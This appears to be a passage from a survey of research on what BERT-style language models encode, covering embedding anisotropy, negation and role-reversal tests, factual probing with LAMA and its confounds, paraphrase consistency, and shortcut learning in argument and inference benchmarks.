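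Recent work finds no simple relation between isotropy and performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that more isotropic vectors have improved results on sentence similarity but not on every task, and suggests that the best level of isotropy depends on the task. This makes sense, because sentence similarity tests usually score the cosines directly, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore an offset that all the vectors share. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), versions of Llama trained to tell similar and dissimilar texts apart generally did best on tests of word meaning, even though the vectors for the words in a sentence became more alike in their higher layers.

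*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that anisotropy may even be useful. A large network that confines its vectors to fewer dimensions might generalise better, and the paper gives theoretical reasons why the syntax of language would favour this. If so, forcing the vectors apart could remove something the model relies on.

Models also differ widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* compared the word vectors of six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic. When the average cosine is very high, even small differences in it matter. *Lost in State Space* calculates that the typical angle between two vectors is about ten times smaller at a cosine of 0.9999 than at 0.99, which leaves very little room to distinguish similar texts from dissimilar ones. This is a problem for anyone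 who compares texts by their cosines, whether or not it affects the model itself.

### What distances can show about word meaning

Comparisons between occurrences of the same word are fairly reliable evidence that BERT's vectors reflect the word's sense. A shared offset affects all the occurrences, so it can't explain why uses of "bank" about money lie closer to each other than to uses about rivers. The labelled tests show that this pattern also holds in sentences outside the examples. A single cosine is much weaker evidence, because 0.9 might be high in one layer and low in another. Standardising the vectors helps, but the cosine still combines everything they encode. *A Cluster-based Approach* found that tense outweighs sense in the vectors of verbs, so two uses of "went" with different meanings could be closer than "went" and "goes" with the same meaning.

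The clusters also do not show whether BERT uses a word's sense when it makes predictions, since neither Coenen and colleagues nor Wiedemann and colleagues tested this with an intervention.

Even perfect clusters would show only which uses of a word are alike. Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the similarities alone do not identify one cluster of "bank" as the financial one. In the experiments, annotators supplied that label. Someone could also infer it from nearby words such as "loan" and "cheque", but only if they already knew what those words meant.

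## Negation and semantic roles in psycholinguistic tests

To test whether BERT's predictions depend on what a sentence means, researchers can change the meaning while keeping most of the words. "Bird" makes "A robin is a ___" true and "A robin is not a ___" false, and "tree" does the opposite. A model that takes account of "not" should therefore satisfy both of these:

P(bird | a robin is a) > P(tree | a robin is a)

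P(tree | a robin is not a) > P(bird | a robin is not a)

On this definition, a model is sensitive to a difference in meaning only if its probabilities change in the direction the meaning requires. Graichen and colleagues' review found that models were weaker where syntax interacts with meaning, so there was reason to expect them to do poorly here.

### Sentences from brain experiments

Ettinger (2020) took the test sentences in *What BERT Is Not* from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Psychologists had designed them so that a reader could predict the last word only by using a particular kind of information. One of their two measures of people's expectations was cloze probability, the share of people who fill in the blank with a given word when they have no time limit.

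The second is the N400, a dip in the electrical activity at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* (Haase, Spychalska and Werning, 2019) traces its discovery to sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks", where the last word produced a large N400. The N400 is generally larger for words with lower cloze probability and higher surprisal.

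The two measures usually agree. Ettinger chose three experiments in which they differed. In these, the N400 did not reflect a distinction that people made easily when they had time. She reasoned that such sentences should be hard for any model that uses only part of the available information. She was not asking whether BERT processes sentences as people do.

### Ettinger's three tests

The first test covers common sense. A man complains that he can't get the red off his face after a kiss, and the next sentence is "He finally just asked her to stop wearing that ___". People expect "lipstick". The alternatives are "mascara", which belongs to the same category, and "bracelet". The test has 34 such passages with three completions each, for a total of 102 items.

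The second test reverses who does what. "Served" is a good ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" but a poor one if "customer" and "waitress" change places. This test has 88 sentences in 44 pairs, and it compares the probability of the same verb in the two contexts:

P(served | which customer the waitress had) > P(served | which waitress the customer had)

The third test is about negation. Its main part pairs each of 18 nouns, such as "robin", with a right and a wrong category, both with and without "not", for 72 items. Another 64 items use more varied sentences.

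Ettinger scored the tests in two ways. The first was whether the expected word was among BERT's most probable words. She did not use this score for the negated sentences, because thousands of words can truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___". The second was whether BERT gave the good completion a higher probability than the bad one, or than both bad ones in the common-sense test. These are the results for the larger BERT:

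| Test | Expected word in top five (%) | Good completion more probable (%) | More probable by over 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 52.9 | 79.4 | 58.8 |
| Role reversal | 37.5 | 86.4 | 43.2 |
| Categories, without "not" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Categories, with "not" | – | 0 | 0 |

BERT did best at naming a thing's hypernym, the category it belongs to. When its first choice was wrong, it only repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy".

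BERT also usually gave good completions a higher probability than bad ones in the first two tests, where guessing would have scored about 33% and 50%. But the differences were often tiny. Among people, the average gap in cloze probability was about 0.74 in the common-sense test and 0.23 in the role test, so requiring a margin of only 0.01 is very lenient.

When BERT made errors on two-sentence tests of common sense, its answers tended to fit the second sentence but not the first. In one test, Pablo wanted to cut lumber for shelves and asked to borrow something from his neighbour. The larger BERT's top suggestions were a car, a house and a room. Some of BERT's correct answers probably relied on a single word in the first sentence, such as "touchdown" as a cue for "football". But shuffling the first sentence lowered the top-five score from 52.9% to 39.2%, so word order also mattered.

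In the role test, the larger BERT used both nouns. Replacing the object with the vague word "one" cut its top-five score from 37.5% to 18.2%, and replacing the subject with "other" cut it to 21.6%. The smaller BERT lost less than five points with either replacement, so it may have relied mostly on one noun at a time. The smaller model predicted "killed" and "bitten" whether the bear or the girl was acting, while the larger model predicted such verbs only for the bear.

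The waitress example shows why the two kinds of score can differ. Both models ranked "served" first in both orders, which is wrong for the reversed sentence, but the larger model's probability for it was 0.6 higher in the right order. BERT's probabilities changed with the reversal, but it ranked no better verb above "served" for what a customer might have done to a waitress. Ettinger concluded that BERT was weak on knowledge of events or on what the roles imply, and that word order was not the main problem.

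On the simple negated sentences, both sizes of BERT gave the false completion the higher probability every time. The larger model's top five words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". It was much better at using a spelling cue, and after "A hammer is an", all of its top five words began with a vowel, as English requires. BERT could therefore adjust its predictions to a small word before the blank when that word determined the form of the completion, but it did not do so for "not".

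### Negated facts and misleading words

Eighteen nouns are a narrow basis for a claim about negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used far more sentences. They inserted "not" or a similar word into the statements of LAMA, a cloze benchmark of factual knowledge, to make 42,867 negated versions, and compared the predictions for each with those for the original.

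The larger BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog". There were exceptions, such as "Lexus is owned by ___", where negation changed the completion from "Toyota" to "Ferrari".

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models they tested largely ignore negation, but their results for the larger BERT varied by type of fact. Its top prediction stayed the same when the statement was negated in 0.3% to 54% of pairs. The lowest figure, for birth dates, is hardly a success, since people rarely write that someone was not born in a given year and the predictions were often nonsensical.

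They also measured the correlation between the vocabulary rankings for a statement and its negation, which was above 0.84 for six of the eight types of fact. Some similarity is inevitable, because a negated sentence about a city must still be completed with a city. To check for this, they compared statements about different people with different answers, such as Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. For most types of fact, changing the person altered the rankings more than negating the statement did.

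They suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, so they trained a new BERT on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The corpus described 200 invented subjects using ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". For some subjects it contained only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, so the model had to infer from "x is good" that x is not bad, or the reverse. The model scored 0.9 on sentences it had seen and 0.2 on those it had to infer, whether positive or negative. Balancing the corpus was evidently not enough to make the model connect "not bad" with "good".

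When Kassner and Schütze then trained the same model to label sentences as true or false, it got every test sentence right. This suggests that the architecture can represent negation and that the obstacle was the training task. But the sentences describe a very small world and all follow one pattern, so the result provides little evidence about negation in English.

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) therefore proposed changing the training task. The paper's added penalty grows with the probability that the model gives to a word that would make a negated sentence false:

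penalty = −log(1 − p(false word | context))

The penalty is about 2.3 if the model gives the false word a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.1. The model also receives the positive sentence as context, which guarantees that the negated one is false.

Kassner and Schütze's second experiment put a misleading word in front of questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answered "talk". The effect depended strongly on the word they inserted. These are the percentages of formerly correct answers that BERT now got wrong:

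| Type of fact | Random word | Right answer to another question | Plausible wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Largest group of Wikidata facts | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Common-sense facts | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

A person who knew the answer would ignore the extra word. Kassner and Schütze inferred that BERT mostly matches the current context against similar text and has learned little that could be called knowledge. A more charitable reading is that BERT was trained to predict words in text, and writers often repeat themselves, so "Kiev" is a reasonable guess for a birthplace when the passage has just mentioned Kiev. On either reading, BERT's predictions are a poor guide to the facts when the context contains a plausible wrong answer.

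### What people do with negation

BERT's preference for "A robin is not a bird" over "A robin is not a tree" has a close human parallel. In the 1983 experiment that supplied Ettinger's sentences, Fischler and colleagues found a larger N400 for "tree" than for "bird" after "not", even though "tree" makes the sentence true. The N400 seemed to depend on whether the two nouns were related, regardless of the negation.

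The parallel helps to explain why the test is hard, but it doesn't justify BERT's answers. The N400 is an early response, and *Dogs Cannot Bark*, a later study of brain responses to negation, notes that Fischler's participants had less than a second to judge each sentence. Anyone given a little more time can see that a robin is a bird. Ettinger tested BERT's output after all its layers had processed the sentence.

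In Fischler's sentences, truth was also confounded with relatedness, because the word that made a negated sentence true always came from a distant category. Haase and colleagues used closer alternatives in German sentences like "George Clooney is not a singer". True negated sentences still tended to produce a larger N400 than false ones, but the difference was no longer significant.

A stronger reply is that the sentences are strange. People seldom have a reason to say that a robin is not a tree, because they usually deny things that somebody might have believed. *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* calls this condition plausible denial and credits it to the psychologist Peter Wason. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg tested the effect of context with sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous". Haase and colleagues report that this time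 the N400 was smaller for true endings than for false ones, with or without the negation.

Ettinger's 64 extra items came from this study, and BERT showed much the same pattern. In natural negated sentences, such as one about smokers who find that quitting isn't very easy, the larger BERT gave the true ending a higher probability in 100% of cases and the smaller in 87.5%. In less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", both did so in 0% of cases. Each percentage is based on only eight comparisons.

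In the preprint of *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger argued that the cause was probably that BERT's training data contained more statements like the natural ones, rather than naturalness itself. The two explanations are hard to separate because people write natural sentences more often. Under both explanations, BERT's training rewards probable words, and a true ending that nobody would write is improbable. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0% on "A robin is not a ___" whether a model ignores "not" or predicts that people will deny only what is nearly true.

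### Tests that supply a context

Gubelmann and Handschuh made this objection systematically in *Context Matters* (2022). They pointed out that "Birds cannot fly" is a sensible thing to say in front of an ostrich, or as a sarcastic reply to another absurd claim. People read such a sentence as if it came from a biology lesson, but the model is given no instruction to do so. The two therefore built the relevant facts into the test, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___". Here "sail" is wrong whatever the model has learned about architects.

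Gubelmann and Handschuh chose the verb from each model's own predictions for "Jessica is an architect and she likes to ___", to control how likely the model was to predict it anyway. They then counted how often the model repeated the verb in a second sentence. The best model, a large RoBERTa with some further training on Wikipedia sentences, repeated it in about 8% of cases when the first sentence said "doesn't like to", compared with about 52% when the first sentence was affirmative. When the second sentence was about Cleopatra, who, unlike the first person, does like to do something, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, which makes sense. Gubelmann and Handschuh thought it justified to say that their best model understands negation.

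Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, found that the comparison was not clean. The affirmative sentences had said that Jessica "tries to" sail as often as possible, so they differed from the negated ones in more than the negation. The second sentence also varied, and small changes in it had large effects. When Kletz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, the models repeated the verb in these percentages of cases:

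| Second sentence | RoBERTa, affirmative | RoBERTa, negated | BERT, affirmative | BERT, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes to | 44.2 | 27.3 | 24.6 | 3.3 |
| She does like to | 31.8 | 25.1 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| She really likes to | 94.1 | 25.3 | 99.6 | 73.6 |
| She really does like to | 99.8 | 55.9 | 100 | 96.3 |

Both models are the large versions. The word "really" led BERT to repeat the verb almost regardless of the negation. In the second row, RoBERTa avoided the verb in 68% of the affirmative cases, where the verb was acceptable, so avoiding it after a negation is weak evidence that RoBERTa understood the negation.

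Their own test starts from examples such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___" and keeps only those in which the model repeats the verb. Adding "not" to only one sentence makes the repetition wrong. Adding it to both makes the repetition natural again, because someone who doesn't like to smoke isn't happy to smoke. As a further control, they put "very" in the second sentence instead of "not". A model that just avoids verbs near a negation will pass the versions with one negation and fail the version with two.

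Of the four models, only the large RoBERTa behaved roughly as it should. The smaller BERT was mostly insensitive to negation. The larger BERT passed the basic test but failed the controls, so its apparent success in the earlier study probably had little to do with what "not" means. All four still chose the forbidden verb in a significant number of cases.

BERT failed in these tests even though the context determined the answer and the experimenters had removed the other clues. The pragmatic objection therefore doesn't explain these failures, although the oddness of the sentences might explain BERT's errors with robins.

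### Larger test sets and GPT-3

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) enlarged Ettinger's tests in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*. They used a template to expand the negation set from 18 sentence pairs to 770, and used GPT-3, a large decoder from OpenAI, to make a separate version with 750 pairs. GPT-3 also wrote 750 new role-reversal pairs, and the researchers removed bad examples by hand. They then tested 22 models on the new sets.

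The original sets were nearly useless for ranking good models. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. For the comparison between the two best models, power was 0.01 on the negation set and 0.26 on the role set. It rose to 1.00 and 0.72 on the sets written by GPT-3, but was still only 0.04 on the template set, so adding sentences was not enough by itself.

BERT did not repeat its perfect score for categories. The larger model had the right category among its top five words in 65.1% of the template sentences and 53.8% of those from GPT-3. Some of this drop is due to less obvious answers, since people's single guesses matched the expected word only 58.5% and 45.5% of the time, respectively.

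Shivagunde and colleagues also reported that BERT was more sensitive to negation than the small set had suggested. For the larger model, sensitivity rose from 33.3% to 53.5% on the template set and to 40.3% on the other. But they counted a model as sensitive whenever its top word changed after they added "not", even if the new word was wrong. In Ettinger's experiment, the larger BERT's top word changed from "bird" to "robin", which would count as a success by this measure even though "A robin is not a robin" is self-contradictory. The higher figures therefore show that adding "not" often changes BERT's predictions, but BERT could still get the meaning wrong every time.

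GPT-3's top word changed in every pair, but this result has the same limitation. On role reversal, its top five words included the expected verb only 24.6% of the time, although GPT-3 had written the sentences. The best model, a version of ALBERT, reached 29.0%. People also did badly. Their single guesses matched the expected verb in 10% of cases, and two annotators agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Many verbs could describe what a journalist did to a celebrity. Ettinger's other measure avoids this problem by comparing the same verb in both orders, but Shivagunde and colleagues did not use it.

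### What remains open for current models

Encoders improved on negation but still made errors. RoBERTa-large did clearly better than BERT-large on the strictest test despite having the same basic design, so architecture alone does not explain BERT's weakness. Researchers have continued to work on the problem in papers such as *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) and *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025).

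GPT-3 is the newest model in these experiments, and it is several generations old. Its results can't show whether the models of 2025 and 2026 still fail on simple negation, fail only on harder cases, or no longer fail. The evidence on role reversal is even weaker, because the larger test set had no clear right answers.

Ettinger's items have been public since 2020, so a current model may have seen them in training, and rerunning the old sentences would not settle the matter by itself. Scores can also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3's score on the affirmative category sentences fell by eight to ten points when Shivagunde and colleagues put an instruction in front of them. Kletz and colleagues' design would be a better starting point, since it can generate new sentences and checks that a second "not" reverses the effect of the first.

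## Facts recalled from pretraining text

The larger BERT correctly completes "Adolphe Adam died in ___" with "Paris". It may have learned from its training text where Adam, a French composer, died. But "died in Paris" is a common phrase and Adam's name sounds French, so BERT might give the same answer for many people it has learned nothing about.

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues counted both cases as knowledge. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence that expresses the fact. Most later criticism is about what this definition counts as knowledge.

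### The LAMA benchmark

Petroni and colleagues built the LAMA benchmark on this definition. It consists mostly of facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. For most relations, they wrote one template, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and used it for every subject. The answer had to be a single token from a list of about 21,000 that all the tested models shared. The score, precision at one, is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the right token the highest probability.

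"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" compared BERT with a relation extractor, a program that reads a sentence and picks out facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The extractor received Wikipedia sentences known to state the facts. One version also had help matching names, so it could get credit even when it picked out the wrong subject or object. Another baseline always gave the most common answer for the relation.

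| Facts | Most common answer | Extractor | Extractor with help | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates of birth, places of death | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Wikidata, 41 relations | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| Capitals only (part of the Wikidata set) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| Common sense | 4.8 | – | – | 19.2 |

BERT roughly matched the assisted extractor on the Wikidata facts without being given the sentences. But it scored only ten points higher than a baseline that ignores the subject. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences. BERT was more accurate when the answer was common in its training text, but not when the subject was common.

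"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" called BERT's LAMA scores a lower bound on what it knew, because a different template might have worked better. The scoring was also sometimes harsh. For example, BERT completed "Birds have ___" with "wings", but the expected answer was "feathers". Later objections were about the answers LAMA marked as right.

### Names that suggest the answer

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT for the native language of two French actors. It correctly answered French for Jean Marais, but answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian. The second answer gives us reason to doubt that BERT recalled the first as a fact, since it may have guessed both from the names.

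To measure the effect, they first removed questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". They then prompted BERT to predict which language, city or country each part of a person's name was typical of, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three predictions. For comparison, they tested a version of the smaller BERT in which a single vector, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, replaced the subject's name.

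| Questions | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Smaller BERT, vector instead of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The last column barely changes, so the remaining questions are harder mainly for a model that relies on the spelling of names. BERT still answered at least a fifth of them correctly, which these two kinds of clue can't easily explain.

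### Answers that follow the prompt

Some of the remaining successes might come from the template. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, pointed out that the five most common answers to a relation in LAMA cover 48% of its questions on average. They built a second set of questions with the same relations but made every answer to a relation equally common, so that the top five cover only 8%.

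The larger BERT's precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. It kept giving the same popular answers, and the five it gave most often for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the resulting probabilities correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the full questions. They called BERT's method guided guessing, in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

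This seems right as a description of the average, but it understates the subject's influence. Always giving the same answer for a relation would score at most about 1.7% on the balanced questions, and BERT scored nearly ten times that. Balancing the answers also makes obscure ones more common, and BERT may have read little about them, so part of the fall in its score could reflect missing knowledge instead of bad guessing on LAMA.

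### Prompts that learn the answers

If LAMA gives a lower bound, better prompts should raise it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for better wordings automatically and raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%. A later method, AutoPrompt, built prompts from tokens that need not make sense together. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the prompt's words with a few trainable vectors around the subject and the blank. Their method, OptiPrompt, keeps BERT frozen and adjusts the vectors to lower BERT's usual word-prediction penalty, averaged over known facts about one relation, none of them in LAMA. With OptiPrompt, the smaller BERT got 48.6% right.

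The training facts can help predict the test answers, even though knowing where Dante was born should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the training facts, using only the words in each subject's name, and it answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly without any language model. It had apparently learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their name tend to belong to FIFA. OptiPrompt even produced some correct answers from a BERT with random weights, which had not been pretrained on any text.

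They therefore split LAMA in two. A question was easy if the simple classifier could answer it, or if a BERT with random weights or random word vectors could after training on the same facts. These are the percentages that the pretrained BERT got right:

| Prompt | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

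AutoPrompt's gain came almost entirely from the easy questions. Its prompt for the positions people held made BERT answer "bishop" every time. OptiPrompt gained nearly nine points on the hard questions, so it probably elicited facts that the hand-written prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues cautioned that the training facts might still reveal some hard answers in ways that their three models did not detect.

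Cao and colleagues found the same problem in prompts made of ordinary words. BERT's answers about where people worked were correct 11% of the time with the prompt "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in". The second prompt is about birthplace, but the answers it tends to produce happen to match LAMA's more closely. A higher score is therefore not necessarily a tighter bound on the facts BERT encoded.

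### Answers that change with the wording

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models gave the same answer when the same fact was worded differently. Their collection of paraphrases, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of 8.6 each. A relation with n templates gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences for each fact, and consistency is the percentage of pairs with the same answer. They measured it on 31 relations that allow only one right answer, and made the task easier by letting the models choose only among the objects listed for the relation.

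| | Larger BERT (%) | Most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right with LAMA's template | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Right with at least one template | 65.7 | 23.2 |
| Right with every template | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Pairs with the same answer | 61.1 | 100 |

The larger BERT's score fell by almost 19 points, to about six points above the baseline, when it had to be right every time. The baseline is perfectly consistent but uses no information about the subject, so consistency alone is little evidence of knowledge. BERT's consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership.

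The templates that are only loose paraphrases can't explain much of the inconsistency. Annotators judged 95.5% of the pairs they checked to be paraphrases. Even when two templates had the same syntax and main words, and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT gave the same answer only 78.7% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT to give similar probabilities for paraphrases of three relations. On other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they left ordinary word prediction out of this training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

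### Unstated facts about objects and numbers

LAMA's encyclopaedic facts are the kind that people write down. Much of what people know about objects is too obvious to mention. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, trained BERT on labelled examples to judge whether an object has a property, whether people do a certain thing with it, and whether a use fits a property. If someone plugs a thing in, for instance, it probably runs on electricity. The F1 scores below are averages over properties in the first and last rows and over uses in the second:

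| Judgement | Random guesses | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Object and use | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Use and property | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Forbes and colleagues concluded that such models learn only associations that people state explicitly. The last row supports this, but the comparison with people is unreliable. The expert judged only 50 examples per task, and when the researchers pooled all the judgements instead of averaging over properties, BERT scored 0.37 and the expert 0.40. The right answer also depended on an object in a photograph that neither BERT nor the expert could see.

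Numbers are a cleaner test because nobody has to annotate which of two is larger. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes on the vectors of some numbers and tested them on others from the same range. One probe had to find the largest of five numbers of similar size. With numbers up to 9,999, it was right 52% of the time on BERT's vectors, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe did better on ELMo's vectors, probably because ELMo reads numbers character by character, while BERT's vocabulary can split two numbers of similar value into quite different pieces.

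Most of this could arise without reading about quantities, since an untrained character-based network was surprisingly competitive. The probes also failed on numbers outside their training range. For example, a probe trained on values between −500 and 500 could not decode 2,000, so it had not learned a general code for magnitude. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) extends this research to embedding models built on large language models and to numbers inside whole sentences.

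### Conditions for attributing a fact

These objections suggest that a right answer is evidence of knowledge only if it meets three further conditions:

- **Dependence on the subject.** The answer should be much more probable for this subject than for similar subjects of whom it is false.
- **Stability under paraphrase.** The model should give the same answer, or a compatible one, to sentences that ask the same thing.
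- **Consistency with entailed facts.** The model should also accept simple consequences of the answer and reject what contradicts it.

Elazar and colleagues report that the larger BERT correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", the Dutch statesman's birthplace. It therefore knew the fact by LAMA's definition.

Amsterdam is an obvious guess for a Dutch name, though. We could test the first condition by asking BERT about Johan de Witt, another Dutch statesman, who was born in Dordrecht. If BERT favoured Amsterdam just as strongly for him, its answer about Pauw would show only that it recognises Dutch names.

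BERT fails the second condition. It completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with "Madagascar", and when the sentence called him "a ___-born person", it chose "Luxembourg". "Netherlands" would have been acceptable, since Amsterdam is in the Netherlands. BERT fails the third condition too, because someone born in Amsterdam was not born in Madagascar or Luxembourg. Negation also tests this condition, and Kassner and Schütze found that BERT often kept its answer when they negated a statement.

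The conditions are a matter of degree, and people don't meet them perfectly either. Someone can know where Pauw was born and still be confused by an oddly worded sentence about it. But the conditions are not too strict for BERT to meet. Its answers about capitals were 92% consistent, and always giving the same answer would get almost none of them right. It is reasonable to say that BERT had learned many capitals, at least if it also passed tests of what follows from those facts.

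### Stored facts and current models

Zhong and colleagues ended by asking how a network organizes information about people and things in its weights. Researchers have since tried to locate the weights behind particular facts and to edit them. The same conditions apply to an edit. If someone edits a model to give Rotterdam as Pauw's birthplace, it should give that answer however the question is worded, and its answers about facts that follow from the birthplace should change to match. Its answer for de Witt's birthplace should stay the same.

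Larger models still have trouble with paraphrase. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 language models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy only slightly, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, and the mismatch rate exceeded 23% in the worst case. Because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, a benchmark with one wording per question would have missed them. These rates cannot be compared with BERT's because the tasks and measures differ.

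The models often got a question right in at least one wording, which the paper takes as a sign that they have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) interprets such failures similarly but notes that it is hard to determine directly whether a model "knows" a fact. A model that guesses among a few plausible answers will also be right some of the time if it gets enough attempts, which weakens the inference. Distinguishing knowledge from guessing would require checking whether the right answer comes up more often than the model's other plausible guesses, and whether the answer changes when the subject of the question does.

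## Right answers reached by shortcuts

A model can name someone's birthplace correctly by guessing from the surname. BERT can learn similar shortcuts when researchers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on labelled examples of one task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the dataset used but not in the task as people understand it. If most film reviews in a dataset that mention a certain actor happen to be negative, a model can classify those reviews fairly well by spotting his name. The test examples usually come from the same dataset, so the shortcut works on them too, and the score is weak evidence of whether the model can understand a review.

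### An argument test without the argument

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, each item has a claim, a reason and two statements. One statement, the warrant, makes the reason support the claim, and the other makes it support the opposite claim. The model has to pick the warrant. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can use something else. The warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

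Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger BERT twenty times on the task's 1,210 training items. The best run got 77.0% right, and the median was 71.2%. People without training averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao were suspicious of BERT's scores because the items depend on background knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as how redirects relate to monopolies.

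They looked for words that give the answer away, and used two measures for each word:

coverage = share of items in which the word occurs in only one of the two statements

productivity = share of those items in which that statement is the warrant

The strongest cue was "not". It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items (its coverage), and that statement was the correct one in 61% of those items (its productivity). Choosing the statement with "not", and guessing on the remaining items, would get 0.64 × 61 + 0.36 × 50 = 57% right. On the test items alone, productivity was only 52%, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "will not". BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and had presumably learned to combine cues.

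The more telling experiment left out the claim and the reason. BERT's best run still picked the correct warrant 71.2% of the time, with no argument to judge. Adding back only the reason raised the best score to 75.0%, and adding back only the claim raised it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao added these two gains to the 71.2% to account for the 77% BERT reached with the whole argument. That calculation is rather loose, because it uses the best of twenty runs and the median fell when either part was added back. Still, a score of 71% without an argument is damaging to the idea that BERT understood the arguments.

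To remove the cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right one. A model that uses only the two statements now gets exactly half of the items right. BERT's accuracy fell to 53.3% in its best run, with a median of 50.5%. They concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is fair for the models they had fine-tuned, though cue words may not be the only cause of the low scores. BERT often ignores negation, and a model that ignores the "not" in a claim would also choose the same statement in both copies.

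### HANS and three rules of thumb

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. MNLI, a common training set for this task, has 392,702 labelled pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI learn three rules of thumb. A model using the broadest rule, lexical overlap, accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. Under the subsequence rule, it accepts any unbroken string of words from the premise, and under the constituent rule, any complete phrase or clause of the premise.

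They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates and called the collection HANS. In half of the pairs the rules give the right answer, and in the other half they give the wrong one. The smaller BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, got these percentages right:

| Rule | Example where the rule fails | Hypothesis follows (%) | Hypothesis does not follow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
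| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

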